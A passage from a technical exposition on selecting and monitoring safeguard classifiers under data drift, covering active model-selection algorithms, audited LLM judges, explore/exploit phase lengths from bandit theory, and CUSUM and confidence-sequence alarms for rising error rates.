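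Labelling mistakes also distort the comparison more here than in the earlier shadow-running example, where nearly all of them cancelled out. Disagreements are likely to include many borderline items that people also find hard, and each mistake turns a win for one candidate into a win for the other. If reviewers get 10% of the disagreements wrong, A's share of the wins falls from 67% to 63%, and the operator needs about 120 labels instead of 77. Paying for a second opinion on each disagreement may be worthwhile when there are so few.

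### Model Picker

Labelling every disagreement treats them all alike. Karimi, Rausch and colleagues (2020), in *Online Active Model Selection for Pre-trained Classifiers*, developed an algorithm called Model Picker that spends more labels on the disagreements that matter most. It works on a stream of items and needs only the candidates' verdicts. For safeguard models with two possible verdicts, the steps are:

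1. Start with equal weights on all candidates and collect their verdicts on the next item. If they all agree, buy no label.
2. If they disagree, add up the weight behind each verdict. If one side has a share w of the weight, buy the label with probability w(1 − w), or with a small minimum probability if that is higher. The minimum shrinks over time.
3. If the label is bought, divide 1 by the probability of buying it, and add the result to the running loss of every candidate that was wrong.
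4. Recompute the weights, which fall exponentially as the running loss rises, and recommend the candidate with the most weight.

When the weight is evenly split, the probability of buying a label is 25%. If one candidate holds 90% of the weight and disagrees with the rest, it is 9%. A label is most useful when the trusted candidates disagree, because it then changes the weights most. The division in step 3 is the same inverse-probability correction that makes audits unbiased.

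Karimi and colleagues prove two kinds of guarantee. The first covers adversarial streams, where an opponent may choose the items in advance. The expected regret against the best single candidate is at most 2√(2T ln K), where K is the number of candidates and T is the number of items on which they disagree. A and B disagree on about 60,000 of every million items, so the bound for a million items is about 580 extra errors. A learner that saw every label could improve on this bound only by a constant factor.

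If every item comes independently from one fixed distribution, the paper also proves an upper limit on the chance of recommending the wrong candidate. The limit depends on the squared accuracy gap divided by the rate at which exactly one of the two candidates is right, the same two quantities that determine the sample size in the paired test. For A and B, the limit is still about 3% after 60,000 disagreements, whereas the simple test achieved a similar error rate after 77. The difference is partly because Model Picker requests fewer labels as it becomes more confident, and partly because the proof is conservative.

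One experiment used Model Picker to find the best of 102 image classifiers on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The classifiers' accuracies ranged from 50% to 82%. Model Picker found the best one with 90% confidence using labels for 13% of the items. Across four datasets, the best competing method needed 1.2 to 2.5 times as many labels to reach high confidence.

Model Picker's guarantee for adversarial streams compares it with the best single candidate over the whole stream, so it does not ensure that the algorithm keeps up with drift. In the earlier example, two candidates with accuracies of 95% and 90% swap places after 5,000 items. At item 7,500, the one that started behind has been better for 2,500 items, but the other still has about 125 fewer errors in total. A recommendation based on total errors is therefore out of date even though the regret guarantee holds.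 An operator can limit the problem by resetting the weights at the start of each identification phase.

One of the four datasets, Drift, contains readings from gas sensors whose behaviour changed over time. Karimi and colleagues trained nine classifiers on earlier batches and drew every test item at random from the last batch. The classifiers were only 25% to 60% accurate because the data had changed since training. The dataset does not test drift during the comparison, however, because all the test items came from the same batch in random order.

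### Model Selector

An operator who has already stored a sample of traffic can choose which items to label from the whole sample, rather than deciding on each item as it arrives. Okanovic, Kirsch and colleagues (2024) built Model Selector for this case in *All models are wrong, some are useful*. At each step, the method picks the unlabelled item whose label should reveal most about which candidate model is best.

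The method first treats every candidate as equally likely to be the best, and assumes that the best candidate is wrong on any item with a fixed probability ε. For each unlabelled item, it calculates how much uncertainty about the best candidate would remain after seeing the label, averaged over the possible labels. It then requests a label for the item with the lowest average. With four equally likely candidates, an item that splits them two against two is more informative than one that splits them three against one. After receiving the label, the method multiplies each candidate's probability by 1 − ε if the candidate was right and by ε if it was wrong, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. It repeats these steps until the labelling budget runs out, then returns the candidate with the highest accuracy on the labelled items.

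The choice of ε controls how quickly the method settles on a candidate. If ε is 0.1, each label on which A is right and B is wrong multiplies the odds favoring A over B by nine, and three such labels multiply them by 729. Okanovic and colleagues expected the best ε to match the best candidate's error rate, but found that larger values often worked better. One likely reason is that the method picks items on which the candidates disagree, where even the best candidate errs unusually often. In the example, A is wrong on 5% of all items but on a third of the disagreements. To set ε without collecting labels, the method treats the candidates' most common verdict on each item as correct and searches for the value that works best on those stand-in labels.

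Okanovic and colleagues tested more than 1,500 image and text classifiers in 18 collections. Model Selector needed up to 94% fewer labels than the strongest competing method to find the best classifier in every trial. It needed up to 72% fewer to get within 1 point of the best, but it needed more for three collections, including 24% more for the gas-sensor collection. The search set ε to 0.5 for that collection. At that value, right and wrong verdicts change the probabilities equally, so the labels don't help the method choose what to label next, and it behaves like random sampling.

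For an operator, the main weakness of Model Selector is that the labelled items are not a random sample. It deliberately picks unusual items and does not correct for this. It also provides no interval that the operator could use to decide when to stop. The experiments suggest that the final choice is often right, but the accuracy on the labelled items is not an estimate of accuracy on live traffic.

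The method aims to find the best candidate for the pool, so it still works when the data drifts within that pool. However, it may choose the wrong candidate if the pool differs from the traffic that the winner will face. For example, if half the pool was collected before a change and half after, the method will favour the candidate that did best on the mixture, which may not be the best one now.

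### Adding a language model as a judge

For a 2-point gap, the operator can afford human labels on the 77 disagreements needed. If the gap were half a point and the disagreement rate still 6%, the operator would need more than 1,200 labels and might want a large language model to do most of the labelling to save money. Ao and colleagues use example prices of $0.01 for a language model's judgement and $0.20 for a human review.

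Ao and colleagues first prove that, without limits on how the judge's bias varies between candidates, no method that relies on the judge alone is guaranteed to do better than a coin toss. Suppose the judge rates A as right on 96% of items and B on 97%, but people would put them at 95% and 93%, perhaps because the judge makes the same mistakes as B. More ratings from the judge would only make the operator more confident in B, the less accurate model.

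The operator can correct the judge's average with random human audits, dividing each correction by the item's chance of being audited. Suppose the judge rates B as right on 97% of 1,000 items, and people audit each item with a probability of 10%. If the audits lower the number of right verdicts by four, the correction is −4/0.1, or −40 items, which lowers the estimate to 93%. Cases where the judge is unreliable can have a higher chance of an audit, but averaging human verdicts on only the doubtful cases would still be misleading, for the same reason that reviewing only blocked items is.

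The correction protects the result even from a very poor judge, which only reduces the number of human labels saved. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) tested a related method for estimating a single quantity, using judges with a constant bias, judges with strongly correlated errors, and judges that all failed together on about 8% of items. The intervals remained valid in every case because they relied on the random audits.

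The procedure of Ao and colleagues repeatedly tests the current leader and the rival with the highest plausible score. It stops when the bottom of the leader's interval is above the top of every other interval. In an experiment from the earlier version, where people audited 10% of the cases, it picked the best of three set-ups for classifying support tickets in all 40 trials, but the top two were 17 points apart. On MT-Bench, a set of conversations for comparing chatbots, it identified the best of six models in only 32% of trials, compared with 17% for random guessing. Ao and colleagues attribute this partly to how close the top models were. Choosing between safeguard candidates that are 2 points apart would probably be more like the MT-Bench test than the support-ticket one.

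The newer version also analyses the case where one human label scores several candidates on the same item, as in shadow running. For two candidates with independent results, sharing labels can cut the total cost by up to half when labels are expensive and runs are cheap. The saving can be larger when candidates succeed and fail on the same items. In a simulation with three candidates and correlated results, testing one candidate at a time required 437 labels on average, while running all three on every item and deciding whether to request a label after seeing the output required 145. The latter also had the lowest total cost of the four procedures compared, including the one that is theoretically optimal as the permitted error approaches zero.

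That theoretical optimum holds only if the operator supplies a finite list of possible descriptions of how the candidates and labels behave, and one of them is correct. The procedure with a leader and a rival does not need such a list, but it tests each candidate on separate items.

Both procedures assume that every item is a fresh draw from a fixed distribution, so drift breaks their guarantees. Testing candidates on separate items makes the problem worse. If the traffic becomes harder on Thursday and the operator tests B mostly after that, B looks worse than it is. If both candidates are tested on the same random items, the estimated difference is still a fair average over the sampling period, but it does not show which candidate is better at the end of that period.

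### Predicting the scores of models that have not run

When an operator wants to compare hundreds of combinations of model, policy and threshold, running them all may cost more than human labelling. *Valid Best-Model Identification for LLM Evaluation via Low-Rank Factorization* (Tolochinsky, Tenzer and Romano, 2026) presents PULSE, a method that reduces the number of runs. PULSE assumes that there is already a way to score each answer, so it saves model calls but no human labels.

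PULSE arranges the scores in a mostly empty table with a row for each model and a column for each question. Low-rank factorization describes each row and each column with a short list of numbers. Multiplying a model's numbers by a question's corresponding numbers and adding the products predicts whether the model will answer that question correctly. This works because models that have succeeded on the same questions tend to keep doing so. PULSE then selects the next model to run and uses the real scores to correct the predictions by inverse-probability weighting. It also gives the predictions less weight when they are uninformative.

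The tests used sets of 1,000 language models in which the top two differed by 1 to 3 points. To identify the best model 95% of the time, PULSE needed up to 46% fewer model calls than the same bandit algorithm without predictions. A version that treated the predictions as real scores did worse than using no predictions, so the predictions, like the judge, helped only after correction.

PULSE compares models on a fixed set of questions with a fixed budget, so nothing can drift during the comparison. Tolochinsky and colleagues contrast this setting with the unchanging stream that the work on judges assumes. But PULSE learns the numbers for each question from older models' scores on that same question. New prompts from live traffic have no such scores, and prompts that appear after a change are the ones an operator most needs to test. The method therefore suits a large stored test set that the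 operator reuses whenever new candidates appear. For four safeguard models on fresh traffic, running all of them and labelling their disagreements is simpler, and no published experiment shows that any of these more elaborate methods would do better on safeguards.

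## Setting the length of each phase

The sample sizes so far assume that the traffic stays the same. If it drifts, even a perfect comparison goes out of date while the chosen model runs. The operator therefore has to choose the length of the identification phase, n, together with the length of the running phase, m, both measured in items. A short calculation gives both once the operator has set a price for labels and a limit on drift.

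### Three kinds of loss

The calculation adds the operator's spending on comparisons to dynamic regret. It uses plain accuracy as the performance measure and expresses both terms in classification errors per item.

Selection error is the accuracy lost by picking the wrong candidate. Suppose the operator labels n random items and picks the candidate with the highest measured accuracy. By Hoeffding's inequality, with probability at least 1 − h, all K measured accuracies lie within √(ln(2K/h)/(2n)) of the true ones. At worst, the best candidate scores too low by that amount and the chosen candidate scores too high by the same amount, so the selection error is at most twice that amount, or A/√n, where A = 2√(ln(2K/h)/2). For four candidates and a 5% chance of failure (h = 0.05), A is about 3.19.

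Staleness is the accuracy lost because the candidates' accuracies change after the comparison. Drift, d, is the most any candidate's accuracy can change per item. As with late labels, the gap between two candidates can change twice as fast as either accuracy, so over a running phase of m items, staleness can reach 2dm by the end and average up to dm.

The last part is the exploration cost. Examining n items costs cn, and spreading that over the running phase gives cn/m per item. Altogether,

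loss per item ≤ A/√n + dm + cn/m.

The formula leaves out some smaller losses. The candidates drift during the identification phase, which can add about dn, and the old incumbent judges the n items in that phase. Both effects are small when n is much smaller than m. The selection error may also exceed its limit in up to 5% of cycles.

A longer running phase spreads the cost of labels over more items but increases staleness. For any given n, the sum of the two is smallest when they are equal, which happens at m = √(cn/d). The formula then becomes A/√n + 2√(cdn). This is smallest when its two terms are equal, so

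n = A / (2√(cd)), and the loss bound is 2√(2A) × (cd)^(1/4).

At these lengths, selection error makes up half of the bound, and staleness and exploration cost make up a quarter each.

### Working out the lengths

Suppose there are four candidates, h is 5%, and accuracies can drift by one percentage point per 10,000 items, so d is 0.000001. If examining an item counts as much as one error, the operator should compare the candidates on about 1,600 items and then run the winner for about 40,000. The bound is about 0.16 errors per item.

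If people label only the items on which candidates disagree, c might fall to 0.1. The identification phase then grows to about 5,000 items, and the running phase shrinks to about 22,500. Because each item examined takes less labeling on average, it is worth comparing the candidates more carefully and more often.

| Drift per 10,000 items | c | n | m | Loss bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 1 | 1,600 | 40,000 | 0.16 |
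| 1 point | 0.1 | 5,000 | 22,500 | 0.09 |
| 0.01 points | 1 | 16,000 | 1,260,000 | 0.05 |

For a service with 100,000 items a day, a drift of one point per 10,000 items is ten points a day, which is extremely fast. In the last row, the drift at the same service is 0.1 points a day, so the identification phase takes about four hours of traffic and the running phase lasts nearly 13 days.

Drift usually depends on elapsed time, so a busier service has less drift per item. With ten times the traffic and the same drift per day, the best running phase has 5.6 times as many items but lasts 56% as many days. A busier service should therefore compare its candidates more often.

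### Using a worst-case bound

A loss of 0.16 would mean 16 extra errors per 100 items. Candidates A and B from the previous section differ by 2 points, so an operator who always ran the worse one would lose only 0.02 per item. The 0.16 bound is much higher because it assumes both an unlucky sample and drift that always moves at its maximum rate in the most harmful direction. Real candidates often gain or lose accuracy together, which leaves their ranking unchanged.

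Selection error and staleness may never reach their limits, but the operator always incurs the full exploration cost. In the first row of the table, that cost is 0.04 per item, twice what switching from B to A could gain, so the schedule that minimises the bound would do worse than staying with B. Before adopting any schedule, the operator should check that cn/m is well below the accuracy at stake.

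An operator who knows the smallest lead worth acting on can use it to set the size of the comparison, and then needs only the formula for m. The paired comparison of A and B needed about 77 labels. If each label costs as much as one error and running the models costs almost nothing, cn is 77. At the fastest drift in the table, m is about 8,800 and the combined loss from labels and staleness is up to 0.018 per item, so comparing two candidates that are 2 points apart is barely worthwhile. At the slowest drift, m is about 88,000 and the combined loss falls below 0.002 per item.

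### When the estimate of drift is wrong

The operator has to guess d, and the guess may be far off. For example, the operator might assume that d is one point per 10,000 items and use 1,600 items in the identification phase and 40,000 in the running phase.

| True drift per 10,000 items | Bound under this plan | Bound under the best plan |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| 1 point | 0.16 | 0.16 |
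| 10 points | 0.52 | 0.28 |

When the drift rate is uncertain, it is safer to assume faster drift. Overestimating drift tenfold raises the bound 38% above the best achievable, while underestimating it tenfold raises it 83%. If the guess is off by a factor of 100, the bound is 2.4 times the best for an overestimate and 8.1 times for an underestimate. An operator who assumes too much drift uses smaller samples and compares models too often, while one who assumes too little leaves the winner running too long, and staleness grows in direct proportion to the true drift.

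Small errors in a phase's length matter much less. Doubling or halving the running phase in the example raises the bound only from 0.16 to 0.18, so an operator can round the phase to a whole number of days or weeks.

Past comparisons give only a rough estimate of d. For a candidate that is 95% accurate, the change in measured accuracy between two samples of 1,600 items has a standard error of about 0.8 points. A candidate that had not changed could easily seem to have drifted by 0.2 points per 10,000 items over one cycle. Averaging over many cycles reduces this noise but can hide changes in the drift rate.

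### What bandit theory proves about drift

A limit on drift per item rules out sudden jumps. If a jailbreak spreads overnight and a model loses ten points, d would have to be very large to cover it. Bandit theory often limits the total change instead. The variation budget, V, is a limit on the sum, over T items, of the largest change in any candidate's accuracy from one item to the next. A sudden fall of ten points uses as much of the budget as a slow fall of ten points, and under steady drift V is about dT.

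The formula for phase lengths still works with V/T, the average drift, in place of d. The staleness term doubles, because a jump may occur at the start of a running phase and do harm until that phase ends. In the first example, this raises the bound from 0.16 to 0.19.

*Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards* (Besbes, Gur and Zeevi, 2014) analyses a method that handles change by dividing the traffic into batches and restarting Exp3 at the start of each one. Exp3 is a standard bandit algorithm that works like the weighted method for expert advice, but uses only the chosen option's result.

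The proof adds up two losses in each batch. The first is the gap between the best single option for the batch and the best option at each moment. This gap is never more than twice the variation within the batch, because otherwise another option would beat the single option throughout the batch. The second is Exp3's regret against that single option, which is at most 2√(e − 1) × √(batch length × K ln K). Longer batches increase the first loss, and shorter ones make Exp3 relearn more often.

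For four candidates and a drift of one point per 10,000 items, the sum is smallest with batches of about 13,400 items, which gives a bound of about 0.08 per item. This is half the bound for the operator's schedule, but Exp3 needs a label for every item it judges. At c = 1, those labels would add the equivalent of one error per item.

In general, the regret of restarted Exp3 grows in proportion to V^(1/3) × T^(2/3), and no method has a better worst-case rate. Under steady drift, V is dT, so the average regret per item is proportional to the cube root of d and does not shrink as more items arrive. While drift continues, the operator can keep this average low but cannot bring it to zero.

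### Why paying for labels gives a fourth root

The operator's bound depends on the fourth root of d instead of the cube root. Suppose the operator will accept ε more errors per item than the best candidate would make. Finding a candidate within ε of the best takes about 1/ε² labelled items, and that candidate remains a good choice for about ε/d items. If results are free, the search only has to finish within those ε/d items, which is possible when ε is at least about d^(1/3).

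If examining an item adds c to the loss, a comparison adds about c/ε². Spreading that over ε/d items gives cd/ε³ per item, which is no more than ε only if ε is at least about (cd)^(1/4). When c is 1 and d is 0.000001, the fourth root is about 0.03 and the cube root is 0.01. To halve the loss, drift would have to be 16 times slower under the fourth root and 8 times slower under the cube root.

A label costs the same however close the candidates are. Exploration in an ordinary bandit problem also loses some reward, because the learner sometimes uses an inferior option, but each use loses only the difference in reward between the options, which is small in the cases where the comparison takes longest.

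Exp3 mixes exploration and exploitation instead of keeping them in separate phases, but mixing them is not enough to remove the fourth root. Suppose the operator labels a random 4% of all traffic, scores every candidate on those items, and always runs the candidate with the best record over the latest 40,000 items. This sliding window contains about 1,600 labels, which are 20,000 items old on average. The selection error, staleness and cost of labels are the same as before, so the bound is still 0.16.

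The choice between separate phases and a sliding window depends on practical matters. With separate phases, the operator can book reviewers for a few days and switch off the challengers afterwards. With a sliding window, reviewers must always be available, but the evidence never gets as old as it does by the end of a long exploitation phase.

### How much old evidence to keep

The best length for a sliding window depends on the same balance between error from chance and error from drift. Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, study a learner that trains a classifier on recent examples instead of choosing among already trained ones. If it uses the latest r examples, its error from chance is of order √(ν/r), where ν measures how flexible the family of possible classifiers is, and its error from drift is at most of order rd. The best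 r is of order (ν/d²)^(1/3), which gives an error of order (νd)^(1/3). Earlier work had established this rate, and no learner can improve on it in general.

The cube root appears here because every example comes with a label. For an operator with four fixed candidates and a label for every item, the corresponding sum is A/√r + dr. If drift is one point per 10,000 items, the best window is about 13,600 items and the error is at most about 0.04. Mazzetto and Upfal also give a way to find a good window without knowing d, which is to keep doubling the window until the newer and older data differ too much.

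An operator with separate phases must also decide whether to keep the labels from the previous identification phase. Pooling two samples of 1,600 items each lowers the selection error from 0.080 to 0.056. But the older labels describe the candidates as they were about 41,500 items ago, which can add an error of up to 0.042. In the worst case the total is 0.098, and the operator does better with only the new labels. If drift were ten times slower, the added error would be at most 0.004, and the old labels would be worth keeping.

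### When the number of labels is fixed

Some operators have a fixed team of reviewers and find it hard to say how many errors a label is worth. Li and Li (2025), in *Constrained Feedback Learning for Non-Stationary Multi-Armed Bandits*, study a learner that may ask for results at most B times in T rounds. They say that measuring observation costs and rewards in the same units, as earlier work did, is often impractical. The same objection applies to c.

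The regret is provably of order K^(1/3) × V^(1/3) × T/B^(1/3), ignoring logarithmic factors, and provably no algorithm can do better. Using eight times as many labels halves the bound. If B equals T, the learner sees every result and the rate is the same as for restarted Exp3.

The lower bound comes from the case where the traffic consists of many batches and a different candidate is slightly better in each. An operator who uses many labels to find the best candidate in the early batches runs out of labels for the later ones, but spreading the labels across all the batches leaves too few to reliably find the best candidate in any of them.

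When V is known, Li and Li use an algorithm called Rexp3B, the closest published match to the operator's schedule. It works in batches that each consist of two phases:

1. In the query phase, it runs Exp3 and asks for a result every time.
2. In the non-query phase, it asks for nothing and chooses options at random, in proportion to how often it chose them in the query phase.

Each batch has T × (K ln K)^(1/3) / (B^(1/3) × V^(2/3)) items. With T = 1,000,000 items, B = 40,000 labels, K = 4 candidates and V = 1, a batch has about 51,800 items, of which about 2,070 are in the query phase. The operator's formula gives a cycle of about 41,500 items, with 1,600 in the identification phase.

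The lengths are similar because both methods balance chance errors against drift, but Rexp3B gets less information from each label without shadow running. It also keeps using options that did badly in the query phase, though less often. Its proof gives a bound of about 0.46 per item in this example, well above the operator's 0.16.

This work also supports the explanation of the fourth root. If an operator in Li and Li's setting pays c for each label and chooses the best possible B, the lowest achievable loss is of order (cKd)^(1/4). Since their lower bound covers every algorithm, no arrangement of the phases can avoid the fourth root. Their proof does not cover shadow running, which should make the number of candidates matter much less. But applying the lower bound given earlier for label-efficient forecasters to each batch in turn suggests that the fourth root would remain.

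### Why running phases should not keep growing

The simplest schedule in bandit theory is explore-then-commit. The operator compares the candidates once, then runs the winner for the rest of the planned traffic. Without drift, the loss per item over T items is at most A/√n + cn/T, and this bound is smallest when n = (AT/(2c))^(2/3). For a million items and c = 1, the operator labels about 13,600 items, and the loss is at most about 0.04. For a billion items, the operator labels about 1.4 million, and the loss is at most about 0.004.

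Explore-then-commit requires the operator to know the total amount of traffic in advance. If the total is unknown, the operator can alternate between exploration and exploitation, making each exploitation phase longer than the last. *Deterministic Sequencing of Exploration and Exploitation for Reinforcement Learning* (Gupta and Srivastava, 2022) presents such a schedule for a system whose state depends on the learner's actions. In each exploration phase, the learner tries actions at random until it has seen every combination of state and action often enough. It then uses the best policy it has found for η^j steps, where j is the cycle number and η is greater than 1.

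The required precision increases from cycle to cycle, and the learner keeps all its old observations. Gupta and Srivastava choose the phase lengths so that total regret grows more slowly than time, which means the average loss shrinks towards zero. They also argue that people may prefer exploration at announced times, such as an occasional survey, to exploration at random times.

This works because the system never changes. Old observations remain correct, so evidence for the learner's choice accumulates and the choice needs checking less often. If each phase is twice as long as the one before, the latest phase makes up about half of the running time so far.

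The same schedule fails under lasting drift. Suppose candidates A and B have accuracies of 95% and 90% and swap accuracies every 100,000 items. The running phases last 25,000 items, then 50,000, then 100,000, and continue to double. Once they are much longer than 100,000 items, the winner is the better candidate for only about half of each phase. The average loss approaches 2.5 percentage points, the same as if the operator chose at random. Identifying the better candidate more reliably would not help, because the result goes out of date long before the next comparison. The old labels also become misleading, since A and B have nearly the same average accuracy over several swaps.

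The formulas for n and m do not contain T, so if drift continues at the same rate, the best length for each phase stays the same from the first cycle to the tenth. An operator should lengthen the running phase only after finding that drift is slower than expected, not simply because the schedule has run for a long time.

### Sudden changes between stable periods

Some traffic switches between a few conditions, such as term time and holidays, rather than drifting steadily. *Adaptive Exploration for Latent-State Bandits* (Jin, Hung and colleagues, 2026) studies options whose rewards depend on a hidden state, which changes at random regardless of what the learner does. The learner can probe, which means trying all the options in quick succession to find out which is best now.

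For two states with different best options, they bound the average loss of probing at regular intervals. The bound has the same three parts as the operator's formula: the cost of a probe divided by the interval, the loss from a change of state since the last probe, and the loss from incorrect probe results. If G is the largest gap between the options and q is the chance that the state changes at any step, the best interval is about √(2 × probe cost/(G × q)). This has the same form as m = √(cn/d), with the chance of a change in place of steady drift.

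Suppose A and B again swap accuracies of 95% and 90%, but now at random, once every 200,000 items on average. If a comparison counts as 300 errors, the operator should run one about every 49,000 items. The comparisons, plus the time spent on the worse candidate after a swap, are then equivalent to about 0.012 extra errors per item. Wrong results add another 0.005 if one comparison in ten picks the wrong candidate. Running the same candidate throughout would lead to about 0.025 extra errors per item. The estimate with comparisons is far lower than the bounds for steady drift because it uses the actual size of the accuracy gap.

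Jin and colleagues also ran simulations with two options, mostly with ten hidden states and 20,000 rounds. Under these default settings, a method that probed on a fixed schedule had an average total regret of 1,137. A sliding-window method had 1,477, and UCB1, a standard algorithm that never discards old results, had 2,763. When the state had a 50% chance of changing in every round, recent results were almost useless for predicting the next round, and the sliding window did worse than UCB1, with a regret of 4,953 compared with 4,378.

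The order also changed when individual results were very noisy. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the sliding-window method had a regret of 2,041, compared with 2,840 for probing on a timetable. Each probe tried each option only once, so its result could easily be wrong. Safeguard verdicts are also noisy. A single verdict from a 95% accurate model has a standard deviation of about 0.22, which is 11 times a 2-point gap in accuracy. An operator who compares candidates at regular intervals therefore needs many items in each comparison.

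If the operator can detect a sudden change, evenly spaced comparisons may not be best. Beytur, Vikalo and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Resource Allocation for ML Model Training and Deployment under Concept Drift*, study a provider that starts training on new data after each change and can send its clients only a limited number of updates. Each update includes all the training so far, and the provider does not know when the next change will come.

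Updates work best when they come close together at first and then further apart. For example, if stable periods vary randomly in length and average 100 days, the remaining loss falls by 63% for every 20 days of training, and the provider can send three updates per period, the optimality condition puts the updates on about days 12, 31 and 66. Beytur and colleagues' formula makes each interval longer than the one before, although they describe the intervals as decreasing. In their simulations, the best schedule lowered clients' average loss by up to 43.30% compared with regular updates at the same rate.

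The best time for the provider to spend its training budget depends on how a stable period's chance of ending changes as the period gets older. If the chance rises or stays the same, the provider should train at full speed immediately after a change until the budget for that period runs out. In one simulation, this lowered the average loss by up to 71.80% compared with spreading the same budget evenly. If the chance falls, it is better to wait before training. Jailbreaks might follow this pattern if most disappear within days but the rest stay in use for months.

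These results concern models that improve with training, so they apply only loosely to a choice among finished safeguard models. They still suggest that an operator could use more of the labelling budget soon after a change, then lengthen the running phases while conditions remain stable. Unlike a schedule whose phases grow forever, this schedule returns to short phases after each change. However, Beytur and colleagues assume that the provider knows about every change immediately, while an operator has to detect each change from a few labels.

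## Monitoring the model that is running

During the running phase, the operator needs to know soon after the incumbent's error rate rises. Audits give the most reliable evidence, but their samples are small, so they reveal a change slowly. Signals that need no labels, such as the distribution of the model's scores, can react within minutes, but they can also give false alarms or miss real changes in accuracy.

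### Keeping a running total of audit results

Suppose the incumbent's error rate is 5%, and the operator wants an alarm if it rises to 10%. The average over all audits so far would respond slowly, because months of good results would hide a bad week. CUSUM (short for "cumulative sum"), which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, keeps a total that discards good periods:

1. Start the total at zero.
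2. After each audited item, add the logarithm of how much likelier the result is at a 10% error rate than at 5%. An error is twice as likely, so it adds ln(0.10/0.05) = 0.693. A correct verdict is slightly less likely, so it adds ln(0.90/0.95) = −0.054.
3. If the total falls below zero, set it back to zero.
4. Raise an alarm when the total reaches a threshold.

At a 5% error rate, each label lowers the total by about 0.017 on average, so the total stays near zero. At 10%, each label raises it by an average of 0.10 × 0.693 − 0.90 × 0.054, or about 0.0207.

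A higher threshold makes false alarms rarer but lengthens the detection delay, which is the number of labels or items between a change and the alarm. With a threshold of ln(10,000), or 9.21, false alarms are at least 10,000 labels apart on average. The delay after the error rate rises to 10% is then about 9.21/0.0207, or 446 labels. At a 1% audit rate, that is about 44,600 items, during which the model makes about 2,200 more errors than it would have without the change. A service with 100,000 items a day would get the alarm after just under half a day.

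The threshold is a logarithm, so making false alarms ten times rarer raises the delay only from 446 labels to 557. The size of the change affects the delay far more, as the table shows for totals tuned to three different increases.

| Rise in error rate | Labels until alarm | Items at a 1% audit rate | Extra errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% to 6% | 9,300 | 930,000 | 9,300 |
| 5% to 10% | 446 | 44,600 | 2,200 |
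| 5% to 20% | 66 | 6,600 | 1,000 |

The smallest rise in the error rate does the most damage before the alarm because it takes so long to detect. A total tuned to 10% might never trigger an alarm for it, because that total climbs on average only when the true error rate is above about 7.2%. The operator can run several totals on the same labels, each tuned to a different increase, but each one adds false alarms.

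The threshold of 9.21 is cautious because, by a closer calculation for this example, it would give only one false alarm every several hundred thousand labels. A threshold of about 4.8 would give one per 10,000 labels, with a delay of about 200 labels. An operator can find such a threshold by simulating audits at a 5% error rate.

A wrong baseline does more harm than a cautious threshold. An estimate of 5% from 300 random labels could easily be 2.5 percentage points too low. If the true rate had always been 7.5%, the total would rise and eventually trigger an alarm even though nothing had changed.

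The best audit rate depends on how often the model gets worse. At an audit rate of a, each rise in the error rate to 10% causes about 22/a extra errors before the alarm. If that happens once per million items, and a label costs as much as one error, the total cost is lowest at an audit rate of √(22/1,000,000), or about 0.5%. Each million items then requires about 4,700 labels and has about 4,700 extra errors. A 1% rate would reduce the extra errors to 2,200 but require 10,000 labels.

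### When harmful items are rare

An audit of overall accuracy can fail to detect the change that matters most. If 1% of items are harmful and the model starts to miss 20% of them instead of 10%, its overall error rate rises by only 0.1 percentage points. The operator needs a separate running total for harmful items. Each miss adds 0.693 to this total, and each harmful item caught subtracts 0.118. After the change, the total rises by about 0.044 per harmful item on average, so the alarm takes about 207 labelled harmful items.

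If the audit samples all items at the same rate, only one label in a hundred goes to a harmful item. The operator then needs about 20,700 labels. At a 1% audit rate, collecting them takes about two million items, or three weeks for a service that handles 100,000 items a day. In that time the model lets through about 2,100 more harmful items than it would have before.

Sampling by score can shorten this. Many safeguard models score each item by how likely it is to be harmful, and flag it if the score is high enough. Suppose the highest-scoring tenth of items contains 95% of the harmful ones, including half of those the model misses. If the operator keeps the total number of labels the same but uses nine-tenths of them on this group, its audit rate is 9% and the rate for all other items is about 0.11%.

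If the newly missed items score just below the flagging cutoff, they stay in the high-scoring group and raise the miss rate among its harmful items from about 5% to 16%. A total tuned to this increase needs about 124 labelled harmful items, which take about 145,000 items, or a day and a half, to collect.

The plan fails if the newly missed items get low scores, as they might if a new jailbreak makes harmful prompts look harmless. The miss rate in the high-scoring group then hardly changes. In a million items, the audit would find about one of the 1,000 new misses, whereas uniform sampling would find ten.

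This second case may be common. Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, trained small detectors to find the mistakes of Llama Guard 3, an older version of one of the operator's candidates. On WildGuardMix, a detector using the model's internal state caught 35% of the harmful items that the model had passed, while one using only the score caught 10%. On a second dataset, they caught 70% and 22%. Score-based sampling therefore works best alongside a uniform audit large enough to reveal confident misses. To estimate the overall miss rate from both samples, the operator has to weight each label by the inverse of its sampling probability.

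### Bounds that stay valid at every check

CUSUM detects a change but does not estimate the current error rate. An operator who has promised to keep the error rate below a limit needs an upper bound on it that stays valid when checked every day. A confidence sequence can provide this bound.

Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2026), in *Drift-to-Action Controllers*, build one from Hoeffding's inequality. An upper bound only has to guard against underestimating the error rate, so the chance of being off by ε or more is at most e^(−2nε²), without the factor of 2 used earlier. They divide the total permitted failure probability, δ, among all possible sample sizes and give size n a share of 6δ/(π²n²). These shares add up to exactly δ, even if labelling never stops. Setting e^(−2nε²) equal to the share and solving for ε gives the margin to add to the measured error rate:

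margin = √(ln(π²n²/(6δ)) / (2n)).

With δ at 5%, the margin is 9.3 points after 1,000 labels and 3.3 points after 10,000. For a single planned check, the margins would be 3.9 and 1.2 points. If the measured error rate stays at 5%, the operator needs about 12,400 labels to show that the true rate is below 8%. The margin is this wide partly because Hoeffding's inequality doesn't use the fact that errors are rare. Confidence sequences that use this fact need fewer labels.

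A betting test gives a similar guarantee and shows how confidence sequences relate to CUSUM. The operator starts with an imaginary $1, doubles the balance after each error in the audit, and multiplies it by 0.947 after each correct verdict. At a 5% error rate this is a fair game, since 0.05 × 2 + 0.95 × 0.947 is about 1. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the balance ever reaches $20 is then at most 5%, so reaching $20 is good evidence that the error rate is above 5%.

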